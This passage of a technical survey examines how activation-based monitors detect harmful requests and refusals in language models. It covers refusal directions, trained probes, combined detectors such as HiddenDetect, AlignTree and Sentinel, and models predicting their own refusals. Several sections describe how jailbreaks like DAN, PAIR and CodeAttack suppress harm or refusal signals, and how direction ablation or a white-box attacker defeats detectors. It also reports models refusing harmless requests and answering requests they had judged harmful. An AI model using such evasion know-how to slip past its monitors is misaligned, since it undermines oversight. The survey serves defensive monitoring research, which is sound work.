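These experiments show that changing the direction changes refusal. A detector instead has to rank requests by their activations without any intervention, and the direction can be bad at this for three reasons.

The difference in means ignores how much activations vary within each group. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently. The mean of the first is 2 higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, and the mean of the second is 1 higher. Within each group, the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second only 0.25. The difference in means, (2, 1), gives the noisy first number twice the weight of the second. Scoring requests by it gives a d′ of about 1.25, compared with 4 for the second number alone. A trained probe can learn to rely on the second number.

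The direction can also reflect differences in subject matter. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares a raw difference in means with a trained probe on Qwen3-1.7B, using questions the model declines because it lacks the knowledge. The difference in means picked up the question's topic and how recent its subject was, while the probe mainly picked up the wording that opens a refusal. Safety refusals may behave differently, but harmful test sets and Alpaca instructions also differ in topic and style. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

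The third difficulty is that a monitor may miss harmful requests that the model answers, which are the most important ones to catch. If the refusal direction helps to cause refusal, these requests will tend to score low on it. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that in Gemma 4 31B, a recent Google model, readings along this direction were lower for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused. The readings also fell when the same request was worded less explicitly.

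### Choosing a layer and a token

The best layer varied widely between the 13 models. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from layer 21 in Llama 2 70B and layer 62 in Qwen 72B, which both have 80 layers. They wanted a more general signal than directions that may simply represent words such as "I" or "As", so they excluded the last fifth of the layers.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* examines where the words of a refusal first appear by applying the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In the ten refusals it traces in detail, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. In nine of the ten, the word that declines, such as "cannot", first became the top prediction between layers 19 and 27. A monitor that reads the middle layers can get its score before the wording is settled, and may depend less on the choice of words.

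The token is usually one of the template markers after the request. The marker is the same every time, so differences in its activation come from the text before it. The last marker worked best in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama 3 models, the best was the fifth from the end, which closes the user's message. Epifantsev and colleagues used that marker for Llama 3.1 8B and the last one for Qwen3-8B. A provider therefore has to repeat the search for the best marker for each model it runs.

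Soon after finding the direction, the researchers suggested reading it at many tokens to detect attacks. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so text that an attacker adds after a harmful instruction can't change the activations on the instruction. A refusal signal could still be detectable there after it has faded at the end of the prompt. But every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token in a harmless document had a 0.01% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a document of 1,000 tokens would trigger the monitor nearly 10% of the time.

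Averaging over tokens avoids these repeated chances but can dilute a short signal. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) maps which activations in Qwen2.5-7B can induce a refusal. For a request about breaking into a wifi network, the effect started at the word "hack" and spread to the tokens after it, while large parts of the map showed no effect. An average would include those inactive positions.

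Karne compared several ways of reading the same model, Gemma 4 31B, with probes. The probes were trained on harm labels, so they measure harm rather than refusal, but they raise the same problem of which token to read. The test used 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, 340 of which the model answered at least once in eight attempts. Each threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary prompts.

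| Where the probe reads | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Flagged among those the model answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the request | 0.91 | 21% | 7% |
| Last token of the request | 0.92 | 36% | 20% |
| Last template marker | 0.90 | 39% | 17% |
| Learned weighting of all tokens | 0.92 | 45% | 22% |

Averaging was clearly the worst choice, although the difference in AUROC was small. The other three caught similar shares of the requests that the model answered, all under a quarter. Moving the probe to a better token helps, but the larger problem remains that softly worded requests look less harmful in the model's activations.

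### More than one direction

Later work found that a single direction doesn't capture everything that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched activation space for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis directions with no negative weights. They tested each cone by removing 256 directions sampled from it, one at a time, and measuring how often the model gave harmful answers. They found cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the cones' effectiveness fell faster in smaller Qwen 2.5 models than in larger ones, and they conclude on the project page that larger models have higher-dimensional cones.

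They also found that directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily independent. Intervening on one can change the effect of another, because later layers combine them. A monitor that adds a second direction at right angles to the first therefore may not gain a separate source of evidence.

The direction may also depend on why the model refuses. A forum post, *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs*, reports an attempt to remove a direction calculated from safety-related prompts. The model then accepted harmful prompts but still rejected prompts in a policy-related category, and the experimenters could not explain why. This is weak evidence because the prompt sets they describe had only 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts per topic. If the result holds more widely, a monitor built from one kind of refusal could miss another. Language seems to matter less, as *Refusal Direction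 Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* finds that the direction carries over between 14 languages.

Refusal is also spread over the layers. In a 2026 replication on Llama 3.1 8B, the single most effective direction came from layer 12, as it had for Llama 3 8B. But when the experimenter used a separate direction for each layer, removing all of them except layer 12's stopped the model from refusing as reliably as removing all 32. A layer can therefore be a convenient place to read refusal without being essential to it.

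In the original experiments, Arditi and colleagues permanently removed the direction from the weights of Llama 2 7B and tested the model on 159 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 79.9% of them without its standard system prompt but to only 22.6% with it, so something other than the removed direction must have helped it avoid harmful answers when the system prompt was present.

### Detectors that combine several readings

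If refusal is spread over layers and directions, a detector that combines several readings should do better than one that uses a single projection. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines layers in models that accept images as well as text, without computing a difference in means. At each layer, it converts the last token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then measures the cosine similarity between those scores and a list of refusal-related tokens. The list includes "sorry" and "unfortunately" as well as "illegal", "criminal" and "dangerous", so the result mixes refusal with harm.

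To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues needed only six safe and six unsafe prompts. They kept the range in which the gap between the two groups was larger than at the final layer, which was layers 16 to 29 in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The request's score is the area under the curve of cosines across those layers. The choice of layers made a large difference to AUROC:

| Test set | Chosen layers | All layers | Without the chosen layers |
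| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text attacks (FigTxt) | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.630 |
| Attacks hidden in images (FigImg) | 0.830 | 0.640 | 0.502 |
| Mixed image attacks (MM-SafetyBench) | 0.977 | 0.960 | 0.750 |

In the main tests on three models, AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmless examples were ordinary questions about pictures. It was only 0.76 to 0.87 on XSTest, which is the better guide to borderline requests because it includes 250 safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. Jiang and colleagues report no catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, so a provider can't tell from these results how many alarms to expect.

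*AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) adds a second kind of signal to the refusal direction. It projects the final-token activation at every layer onto one refusal direction. It also trains support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries, to separate harmful from harmless prompts at eight token positions in every layer. It keeps the most accurate classifiers, half as many as the model has layers. A 32-layer model therefore gives 32 projections and 16 harm probabilities. A random forest of 50 small decision trees combines these into one score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold.

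Goren and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of two kinds of attack that were not in the forest's training data: requests for malicious software (MalwareGen) and prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions (PromptInject).

| Model and attack | No defence | Refusal direction only | Non-linear harm signal only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
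| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MalwareGen | 91 | 89 | 33 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PromptInject | 50 | 52 | 46 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MalwareGen | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PromptInject | 43 | 44 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MalwareGen | 24 | 21 | 26 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, PromptInject | 50 | 54 | 37 | 40 |

The refusal direction did almost nothing as a detector by itself, even though it was chosen for its control over refusal. This is the clearest evidence here that a good causal direction can be a poor detector. Combining the signals helped most on the small Qwen model. A version with straight boundaries instead of curved ones did better on Gemma, with 8% and 29% of attacks succeeding, but it let through 61% of the malware requests on Qwen.

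AlignTree caused few false alarms in these tests. On four sets of common-sense and science questions, the Qwen and Gemma models refused nothing, and Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 5%, no more than it did without the defence. But hardly any of these questions are borderline cases for refusal, so the tests are a poor measure of over-refusal. Goren and colleagues set the threshold to favour precision, the share of blocked requests that are really harmful. They propose adding a lower threshold to send suspicious requests for further analysis, which is closer to how a provider would use a monitor for borderline requests.

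In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues train a small probe on harm labels at every layer instead of using the refusal direction. They then record how each probe responds to harmful prompts reworded in different ways. Some rewordings caused errors in the late layers but not the early ones, and others caused errors mainly in the middle layers. Their detector, Sentinel, uses layers that separate the classes well and respond differently from one another. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. A final classifier takes the combined activations as input, adding about 50 milliseconds per prompt. The exact choice of layers matters little, since a less suitable group lowered accuracy only from 93.2% to 90.3%.

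Sentinel's results depend heavily on the test data. Its training set contrasted 1,000 sexually explicit descriptions with 1,000 sentences about pleasant scenes at home. On three sets of prompts for generating unsafe images, it caught between 76% and 100% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, depending on the model and the set. On a more varied collection called Labelled, it caught only 5% to 26% at the same false-positive rate.

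Sentinel's accuracy on Labelled was about 84%, but the published precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts in that set are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would be just as accurate. They also imply that Sentinel, at its standard threshold, flagged more than nine in ten of the harmless texts. Liu and colleagues report that HiddenDetect reached 74% on the same set, but comparing accuracies there mostly favours the detector that flags more. Sentinel had a larger lead on a set of jailbreak prompts, with 91% accuracy against 67% for HiddenDetect.

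Liu and colleagues also defend reading only the last token. On one of the image-prompt sets, averaging over all tokens gave an accuracy of 33%, about 60 points lower than reading the last token alone. Roughly half the prompts in that set are harmful, so guessing would have done better, and dilution of the signal by other tokens can't be the whole explanation. The threshold may not have carried over from the training data. Combining layers made the detector harder to evade. An attacker with full access to the model and detector fooled a single-layer version every time and the combined version in up to 58% of cases.

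### Refusal scores while a model reasons

A monitor can take a new reading at every token while a model reasons, and the timing of the reading matters. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a probe trained on 256 examples, which were refusals of openly harmful requests and ordinary replies to ordinary chats. The researchers applied it from the first token of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models with weak safety behaviour, the refusal score dropped sharply at the fixed markers that close the reasoning, and the drop was larger in deeper layers. Phi-4 Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose towards the end.

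The researchers traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads, which carry information between tokens. When they disabled 3% of the heads, the rate of harmful answers in poorly performing models fell below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent. These results support the view that something lowers a refusal signal that was present earlier.

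A monitor for such a model would do better to use the probe's score during the reasoning than its score at the end. It could also flag requests for which the score is high during the reasoning but low at the end, a sign that the model leaned towards refusing and then answered. The researchers use this gap to choose examples for further safety training but do not test it as an alarm. However, the probe's two classes of training examples differed in subject as well as in whether the reply was a refusal, so a high score during the reasoning could partly mean that the model was still processing a harmful topic.

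The choice of layer also matters. Yang and colleagues found in *First Token Matters* that the deep layers of the distilled models they studied pushed "Okay" and "Alright" to the top of the predictions and "I" and "Sorry" down, regardless of the final response. A reading based on refusal words in those layers would therefore look much the same whether the model refused or complied.

A model's tendency to refuse may also depend partly on its written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse refusals in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model by changing its activations. They succeeded in 39% of cases when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the changed activations. With the new reasoning in place, 48% of that last effect remained after they stopped changing the activations.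 Each token after the reasoning depends on that text as well as on the request, so a monitor may need to keep reading activations as the model reasons or check the reasoning text itself.

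## Telling recognition of harm apart from readiness to refuse

A high refusal score can mean that the model has recognized harm in the request, or that it will decline for an unrelated reason, such as not knowing the answer. A low score can mean that the request is harmless, or that a jailbreak has made refusal unlikely. If a provider could measure recognition of harm separately, it could tell some of these cases apart. "Recognition" here means only that the model's activations differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

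### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template markers after the instruction. The model has processed the full instruction at both tokens, but the researchers had noticed that refusal depends heavily on the markers in between.

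Zhao and colleagues used plain requests without jailbreaks. They formed one reference cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes lay closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, the mistakes grouped by whether the model had refused or accepted the request. The researchers also examined the other template markers and the tokens just before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

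The harmfulness direction is a difference in mean activations at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is a difference in mean activations at the end of the prompt. According to Zhao and colleagues' slides, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they are nearly at right angles.

The clusters alone don't show what each direction represents. As the researchers point out, the last token of the prompt might also encode harm, and the model might be misjudging the requests it handles wrongly. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, gives stronger evidence. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish the two. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and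 "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The first of these results is persuasive, because a push towards refusal alone would not have produced "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, since "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word of refusal. When the request was about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to promote "No" whatever the request, so the answer about the cake doesn't show that the model's judgement of harm was unchanged.

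Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A provider would therefore need examples from every category it wants to monitor.

### A safeguard that reads the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreak prompts, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. They used the harm signal to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into at the end of the instruction. Latent Guard flagged 75% of the persuasion-based jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. All these prompts are harmful, so the figures don't measure how many ordinary requests either detector would flag.

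The harm signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught the models to accept harmful instructions. A provider could therefore still use it to detect harmful requests when a customer's fine-tuned model no longer refuses them.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested this kind of signal on 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3), with three versions from each: the base model, the chat model, and a chat model with the refusal direction removed from its weights. For each model, Llorente-Saguer calculated a harm direction from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. The test set had 670 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones, 550 of which came from sources not used to fit the direction.

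The table compares a plain difference in means with a direction adjusted to rank the training examples as well as possible. It also includes Llorente-Saguer's retest of Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests flagged at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted direction, mean of 12 models | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference in means, mean of 12 models | 0.975 | 70.6% |
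| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |

The AUROCs of the two directions differ by only 0.007, but the adjusted direction catches about nine more harmful requests in every hundred. A 1% false alarm rate allows seven false alarms on this test set, so a few unusual requests could change these figures. Latent Guard did much worse than Llama Guard 3 on these plain requests but better on persuasion prompts, which suggests that any advantage of the internal signal is in catching jailbreaks.

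Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The base models, which have had no chat or safety training, scored nearly as well as the chat models. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the mechanism that produces refusals. It also reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 in larger Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

A direction calculated for one version of a model may not work on another. Llorente-Saguer applied the direction from the Gemma 3 base model to the chat model, and it caught only 17.5% of harmful requests, while the chat model's own direction caught 75.1%. AUROC fell by only 0.057. A provider should recalculate the direction after each round of training and check the catch rate as well as the AUROC.

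Detection also depends on where the detector reads the activations. The main results used each activation's highest value across the request's tokens. On the four chat models, reading the activations at the last template marker instead, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal rather than harm, raised the average catch rate from 81.3% to 90.8%. A refusal signal probably works as a harm detector here because the test set is made up of openly harmful requests, most of which models refuse. The refusal and harm signals differ only on requests that the model handles wrongly, and this test set was not designed to include many of those.

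The direction found at the last marker was about 73° from the one found in the request's tokens. Removing the last-marker direction barely affected detection from the request's tokens. Both results are consistent with separate signals, but Llorente-Saguer cautions that reading the same feature in two ways could also give different directions.

### Four combinations of the two signals

A monitor that reads both signals can sort requests into four cases:

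| Harm recognised | Refusal likely | Usual interpretation | Other requests that can fall here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Harmful request that the model will refuse | Jailbreaks that fail |
| Yes | No | Manipulated request | Plain harmful requests that the model accepts |
| No | Yes | Over-refusal | Questions the model can't answer; some jailbreaks |
| No | No | Harmless request | Jailbreaks that hide the harm from the model |

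Researchers have measured where groups of requests fall in this table, but the reasons they fall there are inferred. For example, the harmful requests that the model accepted in Zhao and colleagues' work show recognised harm without refusal, even though nobody had manipulated them. The difference may not matter much to a provider, since jailbreaks and unmanipulated harmful requests both deserve a review. But none of these experiments measured what share of the requests that show recognised harm without refusal are jailbreaks, so a monitor can't treat that combination as proof of an attack.

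*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides the best support for the usual interpretation. The study tested jailbreaks that require only sending prompts. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They divided this by the difference without a jailbreak, so a value of 1 means no change. In three models, when the jailbreak succeeded, the value in the later layers was still 0.75 to 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers where the reply begins. When the model still refused, the value at those markers was 0.26 to 0.30, so most of the drop there happened whether or not the jailbreak worked.

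Chowdhury and colleagues also shifted the activations at those markers back towards their usual values. This restored refusal in up to 100% of cases at the best settings, but they chose those settings using the same requests. The result shows that activations at the markers influence refusal. However, the harm measurement is an average over many requests, so it does not show how well a monitor could classify a single one.

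Other jailbreaks don't follow this pattern. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B for successful prompts from three published attack methods, which also need only the ability to send prompts. DAN kept the harm signal and suppressed the refusal signal, as the usual interpretation predicts. PAIR produced a low harm signal and a high refusal signal. CodeAttack suppressed both, and its prompts looked much like harmless requests.

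PAIR is a serious problem for interpreting the third case as over-refusal. A provider that used this combination to decide which refusals to overrule, or which requests to exempt from review, could let PAIR attacks through. A high projection onto the refusal direction also doesn't guarantee a refusal, since the model had answered all of the PAIR prompts. CodeAttack would escape a monitor that reads only the prompt, however the monitor combines the two signals.

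Chua and colleagues found that some of the missing harm signal returns once the model starts to reply. For DAN and PAIR, the activations during the reply resembled those for openly harmful replies. For CodeAttack, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those for harmless replies. Monitoring the reply as well as the prompt could therefore help. However, the researchers measured each group at the token where its signal peaked, which a monitor would not know in advance.

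Their attempt to fix the problem by training indirectly supports these measurements. They fine-tuned the model so that the harm and refusal signals rise together on harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR's success rate fell from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's fell only from 35% to 29%. That smaller drop would be expected if CodeAttack leaves hardly any harm signal in the activations, because the training would have little to strengthen. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts also showed both signals, so a monitor that relies on a mismatch between the signals would have less to detect in a model trained this way.

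The choice of layer also limits the method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged in the later layers. Chua and colleagues took their readings at layer 27 of 32, within the last fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues excluded when choosing their refusal directions. A provider that reuses a refusal direction from a middle layer may find that its two scores measure almost the same thing.

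Recognition can also weaken along with refusal even without an elaborate attack. Karne's probes missed most of the indirectly worded harmful requests that Gemma 4 31B answered, so most of those requests would fall in the fourth case, along with harmless ones.

### Whether the detectors learn harm or wording

All of this assumes that a harm score measures harm, but a detector may instead learn differences in style between the harmful and harmless test sets. Llorente-Saguer found an extreme example while preparing the data. Every harmful request in AdvBench ended in a full stop, while hardly any of the ordinary instructions did, so a detector that checked only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the punctuation before running the tests.

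Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes in general learn this kind of pattern. They trained probes on the activations of seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. When the test requests came from the same sources as the training data, the probes were right more than 98% of the time. On new sources, they missed most harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained with one set of harmful requests flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, and a probe trained with another set flagged 15.2% and 7.5%. Probes on larger models did no better.

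A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to activations, was also right more than 95% of the time on most pairs of familiar sources. Probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has happened, scored 94% to 98%. A probe's high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that it uses anything deeper than wording.

In their most direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless versions. The table shows how often probes correctly labeled each version of the AdvBench requests. The correct label is "harmful" for the original requests and "harmless" for the other two versions.

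| Model | Original | Harmless, same structure | Harmless, rephrased |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probe on Llama classified about four in five of the harmless requests as harmful when they kept the original structure, but almost none after rephrasing. Innocent uses of alarming words also caused the probes to flag 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as harmful.

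These results are strong evidence against the probes that Wang and colleagues trained, but they don't show that the activations lack a usable harm signal. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The training data probably explains much of the probes' failure. If the harmful and harmless examples differ in style, a probe can learn to separate them by style instead of harm. For example, if the harmful examples are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, it may learn to treat instructions as harmless. That would explain why one probe flagged no HarmBench requests, when guessing would have flagged half. Wang and colleagues also tried other types of classifier, but trained them on the same kind of data, so those classifiers could have learned the same shortcut.

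Llorente-Saguer's directions generalised much better. They were derived using harmful examples from AdvBench, and their AUROC on two held-out sources, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, was at least 0.96 on average. Some of the difference may come from how the two studies measured success. Wang and colleagues report how many requests crossed a fixed threshold, so a detector that still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones can score badly on their test if all its scores shift. Such a shift doesn't change AUROC, but it can cause a deployed monitor to misclassify requests.

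Llorente-Saguer's results also leave some doubt about what the directions detect. The directions separated harmful requests from XSTest's safe look-alikes slightly better than from ordinary instructions. If they measured only harm, the look-alikes should have been at least as hard to separate. Some other difference between the sources, such as length or sentence form, may have made the look-alikes easier.

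Chowdhury and colleagues matched each harmful request with a harmless one, which removes much of the difference in style. The two groups still had different activations, so topic and form can't fully explain the difference. But the pairs differ in the words that make one request harmful, and a detector could rely on those. The researchers did not have the pairs independently checked, and they found one supposedly harmless request that was still harmful.

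Zhao and colleagues' results are harder to explain by wording alone. Harmless requests that a model refuses are often worded like harmful ones, yet their activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those of other harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction also changed the model's answer about whether a request was harmful, even though the request stayed the same. Both results suggest that the model uses information in this direction to judge harm, although a detector built from it can also pick up other patterns.

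The choice of training examples is therefore as important as the choice of token or layer. A provider can include harmless requests with the same structure and vocabulary as the harmful ones, and reserve entire data sources for testing. Combining more of the model's activations may also help. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues use probes to find safety-relevant neurons throughout the model, then weight the layers to build a harm detector. But more activations won't remove a shortcut in the training data, and Wang and colleagues found the same failure at the first, middle and last layers.

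### Declining for lack of knowledge

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* studies refusals due to lack of knowledge, using 784 factual questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, got 402 wrong and declined 147. It declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and confidently gave wrong answers to many older, obscure ones. It therefore seems to have responded to the date rather than to its own uncertainty.

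Probes on the activations just before the reply could predict whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. To check that the probes weren't relying only on features of the question, the study compared them with classifiers given only the question's text, subject and expected difficulty. The probes beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. On Llama 3.2 3B, their 2.2-point advantage was too small to distinguish from chance variation.

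Steering showed that the direction found this way mostly controls how the reply opens. When pushed strongly towards refusal, Qwen began with a typical refusal phrase on every question it had previously got wrong, but it completed the refusal only 30% of the time and otherwise went on to answer. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left most correct answers correct. A high score on this direction therefore indicates that a reply is likely to open like a refusal, but it is weak evidence of whether the model has the information.

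No one has established whether this direction is the same as the one for safety refusals, and the study did not test it. Some evidence suggests the two could be confused. A feature associated with apologies was active in 97% of Qwen's refusals for lack of knowledge, even though the replies never used words such as "sorry". HiddenDetect, which checks the activations for such words, could therefore respond to questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer as well as to harmful ones.

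A model may refuse a question about a recent film award because its training data doesn't contain the answer. Adding a harm score should help keep such refusals out of a safety review, because the question is harmless. It won't separate them from over-refusals, which also combine a high refusal score with a low harm score. A provider correcting over-refusal needs to tell the two apart, because a model that declines a harmless question for safety reasons may well be able to answer it correctly, while one that lacks the information will probably make up an answer if pushed to reply.

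## Asking the model to judge the request or predict its own refusal

A provider can also ask the model in words, either before it replies (whether it would refuse the request, and how sure it is) or afterward (whether the conversation was harmful). This works even with models that return only text, and the answer can include a reason for the score, which probabilities and activations don't give.

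A model's answers about a request are useful as a signal only because they can differ from what the model does. In early 2025 CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, asked several large models whether prompts were harmful and compared their answers with their responses to the same prompts. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that the two disagreed on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on more than half for Mistral Large and Grok-2. Models refused some prompts they had called benign and answered some they had called harmful. Many of the prompts were jailbreaks, so disagreement is probably rarer in ordinary traffic. CeSIA left out the Llama models because they often gave no usable answer when asked whether a prompt was harmful.

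### Predicting a refusal beforehand

Gondil tested how well Claude Sonnet 4, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, and Llama 3.1 405B predict their own refusals. Each model read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, gave its confidence from 1 to 5, and rated the request's harm. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of the prediction, and replied. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals.

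The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from safe educational questions (level 1) to openly harmful requests from AdvBench (level 5). Level 3, for borderline requests, had 100, and the other levels had 50 each. Adding two paraphrases of each request gave roughly 900 predictions per model and 3,754 in all.

| Model | d′ | c | Correct predictions | Calibration error | Share made at confidence 5 | Correct at confidence 5 |
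| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | +0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 85.4% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 65.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | +0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 87.0% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 79.1% | 76.3% |

A negative c here means the model predicted refusal too readily. The calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its predictions that were correct, so 0 means perfect calibration.

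These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most of the requests were easy to predict. Gondil reports a refusal rate of 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. Consider a rule that uses only the harm label, predicting refusal at levels 4 and 5 and compliance at lower levels. If the models answered nearly everything at levels 1 and 2 and refused nearly everything at level 5, this rule would be right about 93% of the time, which is as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4.

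A model could therefore do well by judging the request as an outside reader would, without access to its own workings. Research has not settled whether models have such access. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of experiments in which researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. A monitor only needs predictions that match the model's behaviour, whether or not they come from real introspection. But if they come from judging the request, a different and cheaper model might make them equally well.

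### Accuracy near the border

Gondil also grouped the requests by how often each model had refused them. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in each group.

| Refusal rate for the request | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–20% | 98.8 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 77.8 | 75.0 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 78.8 | 75.0 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
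| 80–100% | 96.5 | 100 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

Accuracy drops sharply in the two middle groups, but some of that drop is unavoidable. Most requests had three replies, so in these groups one reply usually differed from the other two. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and Llama did no better. The Claude models did somewhat better, which suggests that they anticipated some of the effect of rewording, though each had only 32 to 38 requests in these groups.

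Sensitivity also fell near the border between answering and refusing. For GPT-5.2, d′ was 1.78 for requests it almost always answered and 0.51 for those it usually answered. The first figure is unreliable because its hit rate is estimated from very few refusals.

Errors were most common at level 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of those requests, compared with 9.0% of the supposedly borderline ones at level 3. In 60 of its 63 errors, it predicted a refusal and then answered. Gondil suggests that the model recognises these requests as harmful but needs more than that recognition to refuse. These errors lower the model's self-prediction score, but they are the cases that matter to a monitor, because the model expressed hesitation about a request it then answered. Some models provide this signal less than others. GPT-5.2 made 45 errors of this kind and 55 of the opposite kind, where it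 expected to comply and then refused.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models, with GPT-5.2's falling to 56.8%. Accuracy hardly changed for Llama, which rarely refuses in part. A provider whose model often declines one part of a request and helps with the rest would need to ask about partial refusals separately.

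### What routing by confidence gains

A provider can accept the confident predictions and send the other requests to a slower check. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepting only predictions at confidence 5 raises accuracy from 95.7% to 98.3% and leaves 14.6% of requests for the check. Gondil's figures imply that this group contains about two thirds of the model's errors, though about 80% of the predictions in it were right.

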